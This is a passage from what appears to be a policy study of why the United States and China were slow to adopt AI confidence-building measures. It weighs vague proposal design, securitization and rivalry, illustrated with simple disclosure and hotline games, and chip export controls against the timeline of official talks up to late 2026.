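Two scholars from CISS, the centre at Tsinghua University, replied. Sun Chenghao agreed that the probabilities cannot be calculated for now and proposed dealing with mature systems first while watching newer ones in case they mature suddenly. But Sun doubted that even the best ranking would bring stability without political trust. Xiao Qian went further, in a reply that CISS also published on its own site in November 2025. Xiao treats the lack of a method as part of the security dilemma between the two countries and calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". On this reading, the proposals were vague partly because the two sides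 could not talk frankly enough to make them precise.

Xiao's argument is plausible but a little circular, because she also recommends joint work on a ranking as a way to start building trust. Sisson says that uncertainty about method is no excuse for inaction, and she seems right. Two navies can agree on how their drones should pass each other without first ranking every way a war might start. In 2026 Tsinghua CISS suggested that the renewed official dialogue simply work from three broad categories: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks.

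### Whose job was it?

In 2013, a UN expert group on space security proposed a test for CBMs, which Puscas reproduces. A proposal should specify who will carry out the measure, what exactly they will do, and why, when and how they will do it. It should also give the same details for how others will confirm that they did it. Incident sharing, as Shoker and colleagues described it, does badly on this test because it leaves open who would report what, and when, so a government could reasonably conclude that reporting was somebody else's job.

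It was also unclear which agencies within each government should be responsible. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies or groups of agencies with some part in frontier AI, and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or for diplomacy with China on reducing risks. China has a similar problem, with its internet regulator, several ministries and the military all involved. Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing the US State Department with CAISI, the government body that tests advanced models, and the Chinese foreign ministry with the internet regulator. In each pair, the first would handle diplomacy and the second would provide technical knowledge.

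This probably slowed the frontier-model proposals. It explains less about the military proposals, because the CNAS catalog was addressed to defence ministries, which have offices for this kind of work.

States also meant different things by a CBM. Puscas found that countries with opposed positions in the UN talks on autonomous weapons all supported CBMs, but each country's idea of them matched its existing position. Pakistan wanted CBMs to complement binding rules, while Turkey wanted to give them priority as a step towards further progress. At UNIDIR's 2024 workshop, some delegates described CBMs as a way to start a conversation before anyone regulates the technology. Others stressed training and expertise for countries that don't develop AI, and some recalled that CBMs had historically been agreements between adversaries.

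The delegates' scores suggest that clarity was not their main concern. They rated the acceptability of paying for training in the legal review of AI weapons at 3.3 out of 4, but that of publishing an outline of their own reviews at 3.0. Both requests are clear, and publishing an outline costs little. Puscas infers that states may be less willing to share information about their own procedures. The difference is small, and so is the sample, but it suggests that disclosure was the obstacle. Puscas concludes that the difficulty lay in how far states were willing to commit, not in a lack of interest.

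### The comparison with cyber

Cyber weapons are hard to cover with CBMs for most of the same reasons as AI. They are invisible and easy to copy, civilians and soldiers use the same networks, and governments disagree about basic terms. States adopted cyber CBMs anyway, first in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include the United States and Russia, and later at the UN.

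Governments agreed on confidence-building measures for cyber by leaving the hard questions open. The OSCE's first set of measures acknowledged that its members had no agreed terminology and asked each of them to share a list of its own terms, with a common glossary as a later goal. At the UN, governments agreed to explain how each of them classifies incidents by scale and seriousness, so none had to accept a common threshold. They also agreed to name contact points and to practise using them in exercises. None of this depends on anything specific to cyber, and the Brookings and Tsinghua teams used the same method for AI. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes how they compared the two governments' published definitions of six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems", without seeking shared definitions.

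So the lack of a definition does not prevent adoption. Delegates at the UNIDIR workshop made the same point about space, where states developed CBMs without ever defining a space weapon.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Cyber had a community of emergency-response teams that already handled incidents and had technical standards, and some of its members saw the diplomats' CBMs as those standards under a new name. AI has much less of this to build on. The victim of a cyberattack can also often see on its own network that something has happened, and can report it. In the naval example, only the navy that owns the program knows that it raised a false alarm. To give notice of an AI incident, a government would therefore have to volunteer its own failure.

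The cyber measures are also modest, consisting mainly of contact lists, meetings and voluntary reports. Horowitz and Scharre wrote in 2021 that the more ambitious talks on codes of conduct had split into several processes without substantive success. The cyber measures are good evidence that governments could have adopted the easier AI measures, but little evidence about whether they could have agreed to give notice of training runs.

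### Precise measures that failed and a vague one that passed

The design of the proposals explains some cases. Notice of training runs, which is hard to define and burdensome to give, was not adopted, while companies readily adopted system cards. But Ruhl's smaller request in 2024, that Washington and Beijing agree to discuss AI incidents over the communication lines they already had, was easy to meet and required no new office. The two governments announced nothing of the kind for more than two years. The US Political Declaration is even harder to explain by design, because its text and the burden it placed on states were the same in 2024, when states were using it, and in 2025, when the process stopped.

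The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 contradicts the prediction in the opposite direction. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, quotes both governments' announcements. The Chinese announcement refers to "AI incidents" and the American one to "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Neither passage defines an incident or gives a trigger, a deadline or a responsible ministry. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* had put shared definitions first among the tasks of a standing dialogue, but the two governments agreed to the channel without announcing any. This omission may have delayed the channel. *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), an EconoTimes report, said that in November the US Treasury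 secretary was still describing it as something the two countries planned to establish.

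## Did US–China rivalry make openness about AI look too dangerous?

Many writers blame rivalry for keeping the United States and China from agreeing on an incident channel sooner. On this view, each government came to think that its security might depend on leading in AI, and so saw openness about AI as help for an enemy. Poor drafting was probably not the main obstacle.

The US and Chinese governments issued joint statements despite their rivalry, so testing this explanation requires separating the measures that rivalry makes dangerous from those it does not.

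### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) argue in *Security* that an issue becomes a security issue because of what people say about it, a process they call securitization. Someone with authority, the "securitizing actor", declares that the issue threatens the existence of something worth protecting, usually the state. If the relevant audience, such as a legislature, the voters or a ruling party, accepts this claim, the actor can take emergency measures that the ordinary rules would not allow. If the audience doesn't accept it, the actor has only made an attempt, or "securitizing move".

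Floyd proposes a different test in *Security and the Environment*. Under it, securitization has happened once a government changes its conduct and gives the threat as its reason, whether or not anyone can show that an audience agreed. This test is easier to apply to AI, especially in China, where outsiders can't easily tell what an audience has accepted.

In this theory, a government can securitize a real danger or an imaginary one, as long as people come to treat it as a question of survival. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) also distinguish the language of threat from the language of risk. Threat language names an adversary and justifies exceptional measures, including secrecy, while risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions such as safety margins.

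If a test finds that a new model can break into banking software, a government that thinks of AI as a risk, as it might think of a new medicine, has a reason to warn banks at home and abroad. But sharing the result would also show China what the model can do, so a government that sees AI as a contest with China has a reason to classify the result.

### What Washington and Beijing have said about AI

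Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 texts and statements from American officials, technical experts and news media. A report they date to 2019, from a commission that advised the president and Congress on AI and national security, mentions China 696 times. About 11% of the codes they assigned to it concerned militarization and 3% concerned regulation. For President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were about 2% and 20%. American officials therefore described AI in different ways, and a body with a security mandate was more likely to describe it as a threat. Documents from the first Trump administration also used more threat language than those from the Biden administration, but the researchers consider the evidence for a party difference inconclusive.

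Since 2025, the most senior US officials have described AI as a contest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts that Vice President Vance, at a summit in Paris in February 2025, warned of "hostile foreign adversaries" turning AI into a weapon. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the administration's July 2025 plan made winning the AI race a national security imperative. On 13 September 2026, a day after the head of Anthropic had called for slower development, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). On 29 September, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he signed the order that replaced "artificial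 intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. The government's AI website, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, now describes "a race to achieve global dominance in super intelligence".

AI companies have used similar language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Companies have a commercial interest in this argument because it is also an argument against regulating them.

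*Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) argues that China's central government presented AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. The government drew on old anxieties about falling behind in technology and on the party's concern for its own hold on power. *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (Liu and Tan, 2026) applies the phrase "comprehensive securitization" to all Chinese science and technology policy since 2012.

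Xi Jinping made AI the subject of a study session for the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, on 25 April 2025. He called for self-reliance and for mobilizing resources nationwide, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). "We must recognise the gaps and redouble our efforts," he said, as quoted by Business Recorder. But in the same speech he also called for new AI laws and for monitoring the technology's risks, according to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes China's latest five-year plan, which directs the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

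Most of these statements fall short of securitization as Buzan and colleagues define it. "Dominance" and "commanding heights" describe something to win, and a government can want to win without believing it will perish if it loses. Vance's warning comes closer. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that the ultimate aim of the competition is an AI so capable that its owner would have an advantage no rival could match, which makes it both a great prize and an existential risk for whoever loses.

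There is also some evidence of changed conduct, which is Floyd's test. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for classified benchmarks of AI models, according to the summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The order's immediate subject is cyber defence, where governments kept secrets long before AI, so the order is only modest evidence that rivalry has made AI policy more secretive.

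### How each side alarms the other

Both governments say these things mainly to people at home. Trump was talking to American reporters in an election year, and Xi was talking to the party. But officials on each side also hear what the other side says and can't tell how much of it is for show. A speech meant to get local officials to buy Chinese software may look in Washington like a plan to overtake the United States.

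Such reactions can set off a security dilemma even if neither side has taken any military steps. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes one case. The success of ChatGPT, an American consumer product, made Chinese leaders worry about losing ground in technology and about a foreign chatbot weakening the party's control of ideas. They regulated generative AI at home and pushed Chinese developers to improve. A later technical success by the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed Washington.

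Better information could interrupt this process, but some of it would also help the rival compete.

### A game about secrets and a game about telephones

Two games with invented payoffs can show which measures rivalry should be expected to block. In the first, two rival states each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to disclose what their most capable AI systems can do. In the second, they decide whether to open a hotline. Higher numbers are better.

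| What the states do | Disclosing capabilities | Opening a hotline |
|---|---|---|
| Both take part | 3 each | 3 each |
| Neither takes part | 2 each | 2 each |
| Only one takes part | 0 for the one that discloses, 4 for the one that keeps its secrets | 2 each |

In the disclosure game, if the rival discloses, a state gets 3 for disclosing and 4 for secrecy. If the rival keeps its secrets, the state gets 0 for disclosing and 2 for secrecy. Secrecy is better either way, so both states choose it and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both disclosed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and more goodwill between negotiators doesn't solve it unless it changes the payoffs.

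The hotline has different payoffs. If the rival joins, a state gets 3 for joining and 2 for staying out. If the rival refuses, the state gets 2 either way. Joining never leaves it worse off, so a state can safely join even if it deeply distrusts its rival.

If rivalry explains the low adoption, then rivals should refuse measures that reveal capabilities and accept measures that only open a line of communication. Opening a line resembles the second game, but using it can resemble the first, because an honest report about a failed system reveals something about that system. Rivals might therefore open a line and then say little over it.

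Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, also described a "prisoner's dilemma" at the REAIM summit in February 2026, Dawn reported. He said governments want responsible restrictions on military AI but don't want to limit themselves while their adversaries go unrestricted. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) describes a similar concern in the talks on autonomous weapons, where governments worry that even accepting a definition could restrict their armies.

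Brekelmans was talking about restrictions, so his description fits arms control well but confidence-building measures less well. A government that refused to sign the summit's text might have feared that voluntary language would later become binding, but it had little reason to fear the text's mention of crisis communication.

### Does the record fit the prediction?

US–China rivalry mostly explains the lack of openness about AI capabilities. The United States and China did not agree to notify each other of training runs or to test models jointly, while allied safety institutes did test models together. The two countries' 2024 statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons also fits this explanation, because such a promise reveals nothing about either country's technology.

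Company system cards complicate the argument that rivalry made openness look too dangerous, because companies publish them even though Beijing can read them. Companies benefit from publishing in ways governments don't, since a card can reassure customers and regulators, and they choose what goes in. The cards show that some disclosure about capabilities is tolerable even during a race, so "capabilities" in the game has to mean the details that would help a competitor.

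The prediction fails for the hotline. If opening a line is safe, the two governments should have done it soon after Ruhl and others asked for one, but they took until September 2026. The rivalry was no milder by then. In the same month that the two governments agreed on the channel, Trump said that whoever wins AI wins. Lonergan points out that the new dialogue and channel would not restrain either country's AI development or alter the balance of power between them. That explains how two governments in a race could accept a channel, but it was just as true in 2024, so it does not explain the delay.

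A small change to the hotline game can account for some of the delay. Suppose that a government loses half a point if it offers a hotline and the rival turns it down, because opponents at home call the government naive. If *p* is the chance that the rival accepts, the offer is worth 3*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*), against 2 for doing nothing. The government gains on average only if *p* is above one in three. If it loses 2 points instead, *p* has to be above two in three. Securitization would increase the loss, since a politician who has called the rival a threat to the nation's survival looks foolish when the rival turns down the offer. Each side might then wait for the other to go first.

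That is possible, but there is little direct evidence for it, and adding a drawback after the fact makes the theory harder to refute. It also doesn't explain why the drawback would have been small enough in September 2026, when talk of a race was as common as ever. Rivalry is a good explanation for the lack of disclosures, but it only weakly explains the lack of a telephone line.

### The Soviet Union was a rival too

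It seems odd to say that US–China rivalry prevented confidence-building measures, since these measures are meant for rivals. Two friendly navies have much less need of a procedure for explaining a false alarm, because neither expects the other to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and on rules for naval encounters even though they had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other.

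Defenders of the rivalry explanation can answer that the contest for AI leadership looks like one that somebody will win, while the nuclear stand-off had no obvious end. This matters because repetition can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two states play the disclosure game every year, and each keeps disclosing only as long as the other does. A state that cheats gets 4 points instead of 3 that year, but 2 instead of 3 in every later year. If there is a 90% chance each year that the contest will continue into the next, the state can expect nine more years, so by cheating it gains 1 point and loses 9. If the chance is 40%, it can expect only two-thirds of a year, so it gains more than it loses. The break-even point is 50%. A government that expects the contest to end therefore has less reason to protect a reputation for honesty. This reasoning also assumes that the rival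 would notice the cheating, which is doubtful for software.

The US president's statement that "whoever wins AI wins" clearly expresses a belief that the AI race has a finish line. It is less clear whether Chinese leaders share that belief. Xi's speech to the Politburo prioritized practical applications, and a country can use AI to improve its factories and hospitals for decades without anyone winning. But the deal is spoiled even if only one side believes the race will end soon, because the other side has to expect it to cheat.

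A second answer is that nobody can separate commercial AI from military AI. The Soviet and American governments could exchange facts about their missiles without hurting a company's sales, but the AI an army uses may be a product that the public can buy. The Conversation reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in Iran. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the Pentagon, through the National Security Agency, a role in the secure deployment of frontier models. A government that told its rival about such a model's weaknesses would expose both a company's product and its own forces.

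This seems right, and it explains why the side that discloses alone does so badly in the disclosure game. But it doesn't apply to every measure. For example, governments could agree on rules for how two uncrewed boats pass each other without revealing anything about a chatbot.

Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that rivalry alone does not explain the failure to coordinate, because governments use the same words for different things. They analysed which words appear near each other in policy documents from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, "safety" was most closely tied to "robustness" and "reliability". In the Chinese texts, the word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was most closely tied to "stability". An American official who proposes talks on AI safety may be thinking of a malfunctioning model, while a Chinese official hears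 a proposal to discuss public order.

Even if word counts show that the documents differ, officials may not have misunderstood each other in meetings, since diplomats are used to words that translate badly. The difference could even help a little, because a government worried about its own stability has reasons to fear AI that are unrelated to the United States.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make a related argument that securitization can help in some cases. A state that fears terrorists might use AI to build a biological weapon will tighten the rules for its own developers, which also protects other countries. A shared fear of someone else can bring together governments that are divided by their fear of each other, so the United States and China would find it easier to discuss misuse by criminals and terrorists than their own weapons. This is consistent with the Chinese account of the September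 2026 meeting, quoted by Lonergan, according to which the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI".

### The experts who kept talking

Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts continued, which suggests that rivalry had not made all discussion of AI too dangerous. Diplomats call such meetings Track 2 dialogues. The participants are scholars, scientists and former officials, who can speak more freely because they can't commit their governments to anything.

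The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua CISS began their dialogue on AI and international security in October 2019. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. That period included the first American chip controls, the balloon crisis and Trump's return to office. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who had taken part for seven years, discussed the two countries' shared concern about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks.

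The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, produced statements at Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that in these statements the scientists describe a danger to humanity as a whole and ask governments to manage it together. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this macrosecuritization, meaning securitization on behalf of everyone instead of one state. Citing earlier research, they note that such efforts have usually failed when great powers put their own security first.

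Xiao Qian writes that the unofficial talks as a whole covered loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, terminology and CBMs. Rivalry therefore did not stop experts from both countries from discussing nearly everything on the catalogs' lists. They also did some of the preparatory work, including three reports on terms that the two sides use differently, so rivalry did not leave the governments short of ideas either.

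The talks are weaker evidence about what governments could have agreed to. A professor who discusses incident reporting has no classified incidents to report, so the participants never faced the payoffs in the disclosure game. Even so, some of their advice matches the game's prediction. Sun Chenghao thinks nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much mutual transparency in the near term, and recommends building on agreed principles before attempting substantive military talks or technical cooperation. Sun sees much more room for cooperation on non-military risks.

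Xiao blames "excessive securitisation" for making safety cooperation politically difficult, and asks Washington to change its mindset. American rhetoric over the past two years partly supports this complaint. But Xiao does not apply it to Beijing, although Zeng had described the same process there in 2021.

Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that competition between the United States and China had brought talks on global AI governance "to a standstill". Two months later, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. The two countries were still rivals, so their governments could remove whatever had kept them from talking officially without ending the competition.

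## Did chip export controls block the talks?

It is easier to check whether chip export controls kept the United States and China from talking about AI than whether rivalry in general did, because the controls have specific dates, while rivalry between great powers can last for decades.

People who say chip export controls blocked the talks give two explanations. Some say the controls made Beijing suspicious, so it saw the US proposal for talks on AI safety as more containment. Others say Beijing held back on safety because it hoped to get chips in return. If either explanation is right, talks should stall when the controls tighten and pick up when they ease.

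### The controls since 2022

The first controls, in October 2022, required sellers to get a licence from the US Commerce Department. For most applications, the department's default was to refuse. The rule covered chips that were both fast and quick to exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia, the leading maker, designed versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 the department changed the limits to cover these too. The new rule took effect on 17 November 2023, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

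Early in 2024 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said publicly that another round of export controls was coming, according to the South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield 'useful' discussions on Taiwan, other issues*. In December 2024 the administration restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips need. In January 2025, days before leaving office, it issued the "diffusion" rule, which extended licensing to most of the world. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

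The Trump administration announced that same May that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. It was less consistent about individual chips. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits, and in July it said they could resume. The American Chamber of Commerce in China described such deals as transactional and not part of a broader change of policy. The clearest easing came on 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the more powerful H200 and its equivalents. Sellers had to accept a 25% tariff and third-party testing, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post by the data-centre contractor Introl.

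The direction changed again within months. On 31 May 2026 the department issued guidance that firms with Chinese parent companies need a licence even when they operate outside China. The guidance restated an existing requirement, which Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, traces to November 2023. According to Brookings, the government used an export control order on 12 June to restrict foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, and later lifted the restriction on Fable only.

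The controls left one large gap, because a Chinese company that could not import the best chips could still rent time on them in a data centre abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely lost access to chips abroad.

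### How the Geneva meeting came about

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. The agreement was part of a package that included deals on military contacts and fentanyl (Radio Free Asia, *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*, 2024). A participant in earlier unofficial talks told DefenseScoop (2024) that AI probably would not have been on the leaders' list without them, because officials on both sides first had to get comfortable with the subject.

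The delegations met in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. According to the White House (2024), it also included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

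Before the meeting, the two governments described its agenda differently. American officials wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced systems, with no particular deliverables, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). "Our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation," one told reporters, as quoted in CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. The same official said Washington would use the talks to raise its worries about how China was deploying AI. China's announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), listed the risks of the technology, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". That last item left room to raise chip export controls, even though the Americans had ruled out negotiating over them.

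### What happened in the room

Each side published a short account afterwards that included a complaint. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said they had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese called it in-depth, professional and constructive, and asked for the United Nations to lead on AI governance. According to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), they also stated their "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression". (Geopolitechs, which reprinted the Chinese original, translated the last word as "pressure".) Neither account mentions a hotline, an incident procedure or a date for another meeting, although the Americans affirmed the need for open lines of communication.

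In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), four people who attended describe a worse meeting than the official accounts suggest. They said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. Brookings blames the same mismatch. The official list of participants makes the mismatch less clear, since four of the six Chinese bodies deal with science, industry, planning or the internet. But the list doesn't name most of the people those bodies sent, and some could have been diplomats.

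These accounts contain some evidence that Beijing was suspicious of American proposals and some that it was bargaining for looser export controls. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see a trap in any American initiative that involves limiting a capability. Singer says that in 2024 Washington rejected a "chips for safety" deal, under which it would have eased the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

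The meeting might have gone badly even without the export controls. Sullivan thinks Chinese officials found the more extreme risks abstract because China was concentrating on putting AI to use in its economy. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that they were so ignorant of the risks or so uninterested in the most advanced AI. If Sullivan is right, the Chinese side talked about chips partly because it had little to say about the risks the Americans had come to discuss. Most of the detailed accounts are also American, while the Chinese readout has one sentence on the restrictions.

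### Why there was no second round

Official contact on AI continued for the rest of 2024 with the chip controls in place, which suggests that the controls alone did not prevent a second round of talks after Geneva. According to Sandia National Laboratories, Sullivan discussed AI safety with Xi in Beijing in August. In November the two presidents issued their statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan later wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the statement, a single sentence, took more than a year to negotiate, so the negotiation began before Geneva and continued after it.

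A week after the Geneva meeting, RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Sullivan says he later urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found it not particularly interested. He has an obvious reason to blame his successors for the break, but his account fits the fact that official AI talks did not resume in 2025 even as the controls eased.

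It is less clear why the two governments didn't meet again between May and November 2024. Sullivan says that Xi and his foreign minister believed in the need for cooperation but saw it as a long process and felt much less urgency than the Americans did. That lack of urgency, a first meeting that had gone badly and an American election are enough to explain the six-month gap. Chip export controls probably contributed by making the first meeting go worse.

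### A dispute over copied models

In 2026 a new dispute over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, gave both sides another reason to call off talks. Distillation partly gets around the chip controls because a developer that trains on an American model's answers can build a comparable model with less computing power.

In April the White House science office accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale, but did not accuse Beijing of endorsing it. The Los Angeles Times reported that the office also objected on safety grounds, because the copying strips away the original models' safeguards. On 22 July US officials accused Moonshot of deriving its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible, according to Pakistan Today's *US-China AI dispute threatens safety dialogue*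 (2026). A day earlier, Reuters had reported that the two countries planned AI talks for September, with Bessent leading the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, warned that Chinese retaliation could "scuttle" both those talks and the Trump–Xi meeting planned for 24 September, depending on how many companies Washington punished and how.

On 8 September three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, in a public advisory on distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). China denies that distillation is theft. Its officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). Developers use it widely, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to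 build competitors. In the same Reuters article, an unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The talks survived, though Triolo's warning was reasonable. The two governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel in the same month as the advisory. One possible reason is that an accusation harms a company much less than a sanction does. AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, said that Washington had held off putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies on a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

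### Controls and talks, date by date

| Date | Controls | Official US–China contact on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on chips and chipmaking tools | None announced |
| November 2023 | Tighter limits take effect on the 17th | Biden and Xi agree on the 15th to hold talks |
| May 2024 | No new chip rule, but more expected | Geneva meeting on the 14th |
| November–December 2024 | New limits on memory in December | Nuclear statement in November |
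| January 2025 | Diffusion rule | None announced |
| May–July 2025 | Washington drops the diffusion rule's new requirements and reopens H20 sales | None announced |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | None announced |
| May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad, on the 31st | Trump and Xi agree in the middle of the month to start a dialogue |
| September 2026 | No new chip rule, but an advisory on distillation | Dialogue and incident channel |
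| November 2026 | Rule on remote access takes effect on the 19th | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen |

The timing of the talks fits poorly with the idea that export controls blocked them. Biden and Xi agreed to talk two days before tighter controls took effect, and Washington had already published those controls, so Beijing knew about them and agreed anyway. The nuclear statement came about two weeks before the next set of limits, and the Shenzhen discussion came in the same month as the remote-access rule. No official AI talks took place during the longest run of easing, from May 2025 to January 2026. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* describes the permission for Nvidia's sales as part of a pattern in which Washington made large concessions and Beijing responded toughly.

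American officials told the Los Angeles Times that the May agreement came from alarm in both capitals over Mythos, an Anthropic model announced on 7 April that had proved very good at finding flaws in software. That is a more direct cause than the January rule easing chip controls, though the easing may have worked slowly over the four months before the agreement. A defender of the theory could argue more convincingly that permission to buy somewhat older chips, with a tariff, was too small a change to remove anyone's suspicion. But that makes the May agreement harder to explain, because most of the controls were still in place.

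The bargaining version fits the events of 2026 a little better. Beijing gains from holding out as long as the chips it might win, discounted by the chance of winning them, are worth more to it than the talks. By May 2026, the talks had probably become more valuable to Beijing because of Mythos, and the chips less valuable. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that chip controls were notably absent from the May summit, partly because Beijing felt less urgency about relief as it built up its own industry. They may still have been discussed, since Fudan University notes inconsistent messages on the subject, including a remark that it "did come up". In July, analysts told Reuters that Beijing's priorities for the September talks included Mythos, the release of future American models and possible restrictions on Chinese open models, but they did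 not mention chips.

It is also hard to infer cause from these dates because diplomacy affects the controls. Washington held back the blacklist in 2026, and according to AmCham China, both countries paused major export-control actions in 2025 because neither wanted to upset their trade negotiations. If governments postpone controls while they are preparing to meet, talks will tend to coincide with periods without major new controls, even if the controls have no effect on China's willingness to talk. The mismatches in the table are therefore stronger evidence against the prediction, since these postponements should have made the dates fit it better.

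The export controls help explain why the Geneva talks achieved so little, and they may have slowed later efforts, but they do not explain the absence of talks in 2025.

### Can controls and safety talks run side by side?

Most American writers think so, though for different reasons. Sullivan argues that the two countries need to talk because the competition is so intense. Brookings wants export controls kept out of the safety talks, and warns Washington not to use those talks to limit what Chinese models can do. Chris McGuire, who worked on these issues in the Biden administration, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* for a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure" on export controls. He expects no good faith from Beijing without that pressure.

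Others would deliberately link export controls to the talks. A commentary on Townhall (2026), a conservative American website, claims that the Geneva meeting produced nothing because the United States had no leverage. But the Chinese side reportedly spent the meeting complaining about American controls, which suggests that the United States had some. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) proposes threatening trade restrictions to get China to agree to slow AI development. Leverage may make more sense for that than for a hotline, which is a much smaller request.

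Chinese commentators are more doubtful that the two can be kept apart. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, cited experts who said that China was open to cooperation on AI but that American "hegemony" undermined it.

China's objection to the controls is partly a complaint for the record, but it also has a practical basis. Safety work needs chips, and Pakistan Today reports that many Chinese developers lack the computing power for extensive safety training and use what they have to improve performance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two governments agree on a set of safety tests that uses 2 units of computing power per model. The tests would take 2% of the capacity of a company with 100 units and 20% of the capacity of a company with 10. The controls therefore make a common testing standard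 a heavier burden for China than for the United States, even if the Americans propose it in good faith.

That is a serious objection to joint standards, but not to a telephone line, which needs no advanced chips and doesn't limit anyone's models. Sullivan's remark about traps also applied only to proposals that involve restrictions. China's conduct fits this distinction. During the four years its government complained about the controls, it agreed to a nuclear statement, a dialogue and an incident channel, none of which required it to give up computing power.

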